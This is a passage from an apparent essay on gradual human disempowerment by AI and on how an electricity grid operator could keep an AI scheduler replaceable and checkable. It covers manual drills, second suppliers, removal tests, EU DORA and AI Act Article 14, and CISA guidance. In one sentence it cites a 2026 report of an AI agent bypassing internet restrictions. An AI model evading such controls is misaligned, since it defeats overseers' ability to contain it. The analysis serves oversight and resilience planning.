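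States extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. A government also has to treat its police and army, and the groups it recruits them from, tolerably well, because they could overthrow it or stand by while others did. AI could remove these needs one after another. Governments might even prefer AI officials to human ones, because AI officials they could control would not take bribes, build a following or object to orders on principle.

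Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of US economic output has stayed at around 60% for more than a century. Suppose that roughly the same share of output would stop if everyone stopped working. A strike by a tenth of all workers would then reduce output by 6%. If AI cut labour's share to 5%, the same strike would reduce output by 0.5%, and a government could probably ignore it. Wages are an imperfect guide to the effect of a strike, because a few workers, such as air traffic controllers, can stop far more output than their pay suggests.

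Competition pushes companies and governments to replace people with AI, as Hendrycks and colleagues also argue, so this can happen without any AI system seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues expect the process to end in one of two ways. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous but lose influence over how the economy and the state develop. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

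Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies and sharing the proceeds to replace lost wages would only shift the burden from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend for their income on a government that no longer depended on them for revenue. Culture might not correct the problem either. Ideologies that ruined their followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading an ideology however much it harmed people.

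Their best historical evidence comes from rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens. These states can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and have less reason to listen to everyone else. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on tokens (the pieces of text that AI models process), draws the same comparison. It claims that most people in countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two countries are better examples of relative disempowerment, because many of their citizens live comfortably but have little say in government. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, so a country that has strong institutions before the money arrives may be able to keep them.

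Critics have replied that people would still have political power. *How to Count AIs* points out that the profits from automation will go to somebody, and that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. This is a good answer for the near future, when voters could still pass a tax like the one *Position* proposes. It is weaker over the long run, because Kulveit and colleagues ask why governments respect votes at all. A president who ignores an election result today needs thousands of officials and soldiers to cooperate.

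*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the assumption, in scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues, that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people slowly lose power. If mass unemployment left AI companies with too few customers, or unrest cut off their electricity, progress might stall while the economy still needed human workers. Kulveit and colleagues would have to show that AI development could survive the disruption it caused until those workers were no longer needed.

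Dependence must also be irreversible to amount to permanent disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki define such disempowerment as a loss of influence with no realistic means of restoring it, and say that dependence does not necessarily lead to it. Chin and colleagues note that people can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. For example, a country might be unable to run its grid without AI, but its voters could still remove the government that allowed this.

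But people could start to lose influence before AI takes their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will compete first with teams of people and AI, and only later with AI alone. If these teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while people are still employed to do it. Labour's share of output might then stay high and not reveal the loss of influence.

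Kulveit and colleagues argue from history and incentives. By their own figures, AI had not yet reduced labour's share of the US economy when they wrote. They make a good case that replacing people would weaken an important check on those in power. Their claim that the loss would be global and permanent is much less certain, because it requires every other check to fail too.

### Which parts of the theory carry over

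Emerson's account of alternatives applies to AI systems with little change. It explains why the air traffic controllers lost in 1981 and why Anthropic could not keep the Pentagon as a customer. Centrality also applies to AI systems, because it is a feature of the work, regardless of who or what does it.

How replaceable a worker or an AI system is depends on how soon the replacement is needed and what level of service is acceptable. When the FAA had to replace its air traffic controllers, it could handle about half of its usual flights almost at once and about 80% within two months, but it had not fully rebuilt its qualified staff after nine years. An operator of an AI system likewise needs to know how much of the system's work someone else could do after an hour, a month and a year, and which customers could wait.

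Emerson's rule, that one party's power over another comes from the other's dependence on it, fits less well when one of the parties is software. A scheduler that has no goals that the company can help or hinder would not depend on the company, so under the rule the company has no power over it, even though the company may be able to rewrite its instructions or delete it. The rule works better when applied to the operator and the provider, with the software treated as what the provider supplies. If AI systems turn out to have stable goals of their own, they may have to count as a third party.

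Crozier's explanation of how experts protect their position relies on their having privileges to defend, so it needs changing for AI systems. A provider may have similar motives, but an AI system can be just as hard to understand when nobody is hiding anything, and its copies can act alike without loyalty to one another. Crozier also claims that people gain power when they control one of the few remaining uncertainties. That claim does not depend on such motives, so it can still apply to whoever controls the system.

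Informal power can also protect people outside the organisation, and organisational theory has to allow for this. Crozier treated such power largely as a source of unfair privilege, and managers usually want less of it. When the electricity company had a team of schedulers, its managers could not have cut off a troublesome district without several schedulers knowing, and any of them might have objected. With an AI scheduler and two controllers on shift, only those two would have to keep quiet.

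## Keeping AI systems replaceable and checkable

An operator can take several measures to keep an AI system replaceable or its work checkable, but few do both. If the electricity company in the hypothetical control room keeps a team that can schedule by hand, it can switch the system off, but the team may still be unable to tell whether the system missed a fault yesterday. Extra sensors on the lines could reveal the missed fault but would not help the company run the grid without the system.

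### People who can still run the grid

Manual drills keep people able to take over from an AI system. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote this guidance with eight other agencies from the US and six allied countries. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and power stations.

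The agencies also expect human oversight to keep staff trained for emergencies, but it probably won't if oversight only means approving what the system proposes. A controller who approves schedules all year gets no practice at writing them, so she also needs days on which she writes the schedule and sends it to the power stations herself.

Suppose the company has ten controllers who work in pairs, and each pair runs the grid by hand on four days a year, for a total of 20 days. If manual operation costs an extra 200,000 a day in fuel and mistakes, the drills cost 4 million a year. A simulator is cheaper and can include storms, but it cannot show whether the power stations' equipment still accepts manual instructions.

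Drills stop helping once the people who took part in them retire. The company also has to recruit trainees, and a job that software does on most days may not attract many good candidates. The company could combine scheduling with work that people still do every day, such as planning repairs.

### A second supplier already in use

A contract with a second supplier is much less useful than a second system that already works. The company could let a rival product schedule the grid every Tuesday and watch the lines all week alongside the first system. The company's engineers would then have already built the connections, and the controllers would know which of the rival's alarms to trust. The rival would also have a record on real faults before the company needed to rely on it, so the company wouldn't have to start a trial that could take years. A second supplier can also help with checking,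 because staff would have a reason to look at a line when the two detectors disagreed.

Two products can share outages as well as blind spots. If each is out of service one day in a hundred, and a fifth of the outages have a common cause, such as a failure at a data centre that both providers rent, the company has neither product on about one day in 500. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that the number of safeguards matters less than what they all rely on.

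### Records and connections the company owns

Changing systems is cheaper if the company keeps its own record of every alarm, its cause, and every correction a controller made. The company can also own the software that passes schedules to the power stations, so that a new product only has to deliver its schedules in a format the company has defined. CISA advises operators to specify in the contract where their data are stored and whether vendors may train AI on them. It also suggests that operators ask whether a product can run on their premises without a constant connection to the vendor, and that they keep control over which AI features are on.

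These measures are cheap, and they are useful even if the company never changes supplier. They let the company recover the corrections it gave a model, but not what the model learnt from them. CISA warns that a central store of operating data can help attackers plan a more precise attack, so the company has to protect the records that keep it independent of its supplier.

### Evidence that does not come from the system

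Controllers need evidence from outside an AI system to check it. CISA suggests training staff to compare the system's output with voltage, vibration or temperature readings and with their own observations. A controller might, for example, send a crew to look at a line.

A few extra sensors may reveal very little, though. Suppose a serious fault occurs every ten days and the system misses one in twenty, or about 1.8 a year. Independent sensors on a randomly chosen tenth of the company's lines would catch a missed fault about once every five and a half years. The company would learn more by putting the sensors where faults are most common or most dangerous. It could also plant false readings that imitate faults and count how many the system reports.

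Auditors can check things that sensors cannot detect, such as whether an update changed the penalty for idle power stations. They need access to the provider's records, not just logs the system produced, and enough expertise to understand them.

### A removal test for the control room

The most direct way to test a fallback is to remove the system for a set period. The company could do this in stages. Controllers would first handle last year's worst storm in a simulator without the system. Next, they would draw up their own schedules for a week and compare them with the system's, which would still go to the power stations. They would then take over scheduling for an hour on a mild Sunday, later for a full day and finally for a winter week. The company would test the loss of fault detection in the same way, then remove scheduling and fault detection together, since two controllers who can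 cope with either loss may not cope with both.

The system can keep running in the background as long as the controllers cannot see its output. An observer in another room can watch the output and either warn the controllers of a dangerous fault they miss or end the test. The observer needs clear rules for when to step in. In the hazard analysis that Barrett and colleagues apply to AI, the first step is to list the losses to prevent, and the next is to list the states that could lead to them. Here, the loss could be a town without power, and the state leading to it could be a power line above its limit. The observer should end the test when a line stays above its limit, rather than wait for the town to lose power.

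The company should measure how long people take to gain full control, how many errors they make and how much output it loses. It also has to measure errors and output on ordinary days, because the system makes mistakes too. The results of a one-day test might look like this (all figures invented):

| Measure | Ordinary day with the system | Test day without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time until controllers had full control | not applicable | 40 minutes |
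| Times a line exceeded its limit | 1 | 3 |
| Planted faults missed, out of 20 | 1 | 4 |
| Electricity delivered | 50,000 MWh | 48,500 MWh |

The company delivered 97% of its usual electricity in a planned test, where the system can keep scheduling until the controllers are ready. But if the system failed without warning and its last schedule kept supply and demand in balance for only 15 minutes, the controllers would be 25 minutes too late. A simple program that reuses the schedule from a similar day might cover the gap. CISA recommends that operators be able to return to traditional automation or manual control, and the company in this example needs both.

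One test is weak evidence, because three breaches of a line limit instead of one could easily be chance. Even if the company tested the fallback every month for a year and it never failed, its true failure rate could still be as high as 22%. A fallback that fails that often has a 5% chance of passing 12 independent tests in a row (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

Managers can also make a test too easy by choosing a quiet day, calling in the best controllers or asking the provider for help. A useful test has to involve whichever shift is on duty and remove everything that depends on the AI. Otherwise, the controllers might draw up a schedule by hand from a demand forecast that the same system produced, and find out only in a real failure that the forecast is unavailable too. CISA advises operators to keep an inventory of their AI components and of any other components that rely on them.

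A removal test could also provide evidence of the system's influence. If controllers who have postponed repairs for months book them as soon as the system is removed, its schedules were probably the reason for the delay. The company would have to compare several test days with ordinary ones, since people may be more careful when someone is watching.

Testing on a live grid puts customers at some risk, which limits the tests a company can run. The alternative is to learn from a real emergency, as the FAA did when its controllers went on strike in 1981.

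### Withdrawing the system from some decisions

A company can also take back some decisions permanently and leave the rest to the system. Shu and Wei would start with decisions that are hard to reverse, such as shutting down critical infrastructure. They point out that even a tiny error rate creates a large risk when a system makes enough decisions. If each of 10,000 daily decisions has a one-in-a-million chance of doing irreversible harm, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one such harm within a year is about 97%.

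According to one proposed theorem, people stay in charge if AI has no authority over irreversible decisions, no direct control of critical resources and no power to expand its own permissions without outside approval. The theorem largely assumes its conclusion, because it counts people as being in control if they must authorise the decisions. People who cannot judge a decision may authorise whatever the system recommends. The limits are still useful because they reduce the number of decisions that people must be able to make without the system. For example, a team that could never make 10,000 decisions a day might manage the 20 that could cut off a district.

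### What the rules require

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has detailed rules on leaving a supplier. It covers banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial firms, according to EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, so it does not apply to the electricity company. Its rules concern digital services in general, which would normally include an AI system that a bank rents from a provider.

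EU law, as published on EUR-Lex, requires a financial firm to have an exit strategy for any outside digital service that supports a critical or important function. The firm must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another provider or back in-house. Before signing a contract, it must consider whether the provider would be hard to substitute. The contract must require the provider to return the firm's data in an easily accessible format and to continue the service during a transition period. The firm and its regulator must also have the right to inspect and audit the provider.

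DORA is less specific about how firms must show that an exit would work. Firms must test their exit plans "sufficiently" and review them "periodically", but the article sets no review interval or maximum recovery time. They must weigh the benefits of using several providers, but the article does not require them to keep a second one in use. The transition period is little help if the provider has collapsed or the system has become dangerous, so firms must have separate contingency measures for those cases.

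The exit must not disrupt the firm's business or reduce the quality of its service. People working by hand would rarely meet this standard, so it could push firms towards replacing one AI system with another. A bank could then comply with every exit rule and still become more dependent on AI in general.

Some providers are so important to finance that EU regulators supervise them directly. The lead regulator, called the Lead Overseer, assesses whether customers can move their data and applications elsewhere, and can recommend changes. It can fine a provider for withholding information, obstructing inspections or failing to report on remedies, but not for rejecting a recommendation. The fine can be up to 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for up to six months, which adds up to about 0.5% of a year's turnover.

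Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. Those people must also be able to ignore or reverse the output, and to halt the system "in a safe state" with a button or similar procedure. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026.

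These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reports that the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The new date covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an article by the law firm Cuatrecasas. *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that AI built into regulated products is delayed by 12 months instead of 16.

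Article 14 gives people a way to stop a system but does not oblige an operator to keep staff who can take over its work. The "safe state" in which a system halts is the state of the AI system itself, so a scheduler can be safely off while the grid is in trouble. One could argue that a halt is not safe if the grid then fails, and that a provider would therefore have to plan for a fallback, but this reads "safe state" more broadly than the article's wording supports.

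Regulators may also struggle to tell whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there is no clear standard for effective oversight or for how well overseers must understand a system. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and does too little about the design and working conditions that lead people to over-rely on AI. For example, a provider can warn controllers about over-reliance but does not decide how much time they have to examine each schedule.

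CISA's guidance comes closest to what the control room needs. It tells operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, and to include ways of bypassing or replacing an AI system in their emergency procedures. It also advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. But the guidance is voluntary. It does not say how often to practise manual operation or how quickly people should be able to take over, and it does not call for a second supplier.

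### The interruptions of 2026

AI models can also become unavailable outside of tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was suspended for about 18 days in 2026. In September, OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and inference (running a trained model) for its most capable models when that work involved tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). An operator that relies on a single model should therefore be ready to do without it for weeks.

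OpenAI's pause did not cover its less capable models, so anyone who could use those for the same work had a substitute. Pausing training also delayed OpenAI's own research. A business that needed one of the suspended or paused models would have faced disruption too, but could have turned to an older model, a competitor's model or its own staff.

The length of an interruption does not show how customers responded to it. During the same 18-day suspension, one company could have switched to a rival model within an hour while another did no work at all. To measure their dependence, researchers would have to ask each company which tasks stopped, who or what took them over, and what the change cost. The Pentagon's removal of Claude is more informative, because some staff described going back to spreadsheets.

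A provider's interruption also affects all its customers at once, so a second supplier may not have enough capacity for them. Suppose three providers can each handle 100 units of work and each is handling 80. If one stops, its customers need 80 units elsewhere, but the other two have only 40 to spare between them. Half the work can't be moved, even though every customer has two alternatives. An electricity company that wants to count on a second supplier should pay it to reserve capacity.

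### Stopping a model and removing it from a grid

A developer that pauses its own model mostly gives up work that can wait, since it can save a training run and resume it a month later. But a hospital that loses power on Tuesday can't make up for it with extra electricity on Wednesday. OpenAI's pause is evidence that a developer will sometimes stop valuable work because of a risk, but hardly evidence that a grid operator could.

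The developer also controls the model and the machines it runs on. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. A power grid's scheduler is one such component, and its effects continue after it stops. Power stations follow the last schedule, batteries keep charging, and traders have already bought the next day's electricity based on its forecast. The company needs to know which of these activities must stop, which must continue, and who can direct each one.

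A developer could show that its off switch works and still leave its customers without a safe way to shut the system off themselves. If the grid company runs its own copy of an open model, a pause at the developer may not affect the control room at all. If the provider hosts the model, the same pause could remove the scheduler from the grid at a time the company did not choose.

### What redundancy costs

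Suppose the company spends 4 million a year on drills, 3 million on a second supplier and 1 million on sensors and records, for a total of 8 million. If these measures reduce the cost of a serious failure of the AI system from 400 million to 50 million, they save 350 million per failure. They are worth the money if the chance of such a failure is above about 2.3% a year (8/350). They may be worth it even at a lower chance, because a company that can leave its provider at less cost doesn't have to tolerate as much trouble from it.

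The company may still decide against them, because its customers would suffer most of the damage from a blackout. If the company bears only a fifth of the 350 million, the measures make financial sense for it only when the chance of failure is above about 11% a year. A regulator could correct this by requiring a fallback and letting the company recover the cost through its prices. Customers would then pay a little more every year to reduce the risk of a long blackout.

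Redundancy also creates risks. CISA warns that integrating AI makes operational technology more complex and gives attackers more ways in. A second AI system adds further connections to protect. Sienicki and Sienicki note that extra copies of a faulty process can make it harder to stop. If the second scheduler starts automatically whenever the first one stops, controllers who want to halt all automatic scheduling have to know about both.

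Rules about fallbacks can also create new informal power. Crozier warned that rules that remove everyone else's discretion strengthen whoever controls the remaining uncertainty. Suppose a regulator prescribes the date, script and staffing of every removal test. The outcome may still depend on a question that can't be answered from the script, such as whether the fallback or the weather caused a line to exceed its limit. If only one engineer can answer it, the company depends on that engineer to pass the test.

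Article 14 could strengthen providers in a similar way. It has them identify the oversight measures, including those the operator must carry out. This is sensible because the provider usually knows the system best, but it also gives the provider a large say in what the controllers can observe and reverse. Independent sensors partly address this because the operator can choose them without the provider's help.

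A regulator could reduce the problem by prescribing the result instead of the procedure. For example, it could require the company to rebalance the grid within 15 minutes on a day the regulator picks, with whoever is on shift. The company could not rely on a single expert, because that person might be at home when the test began.
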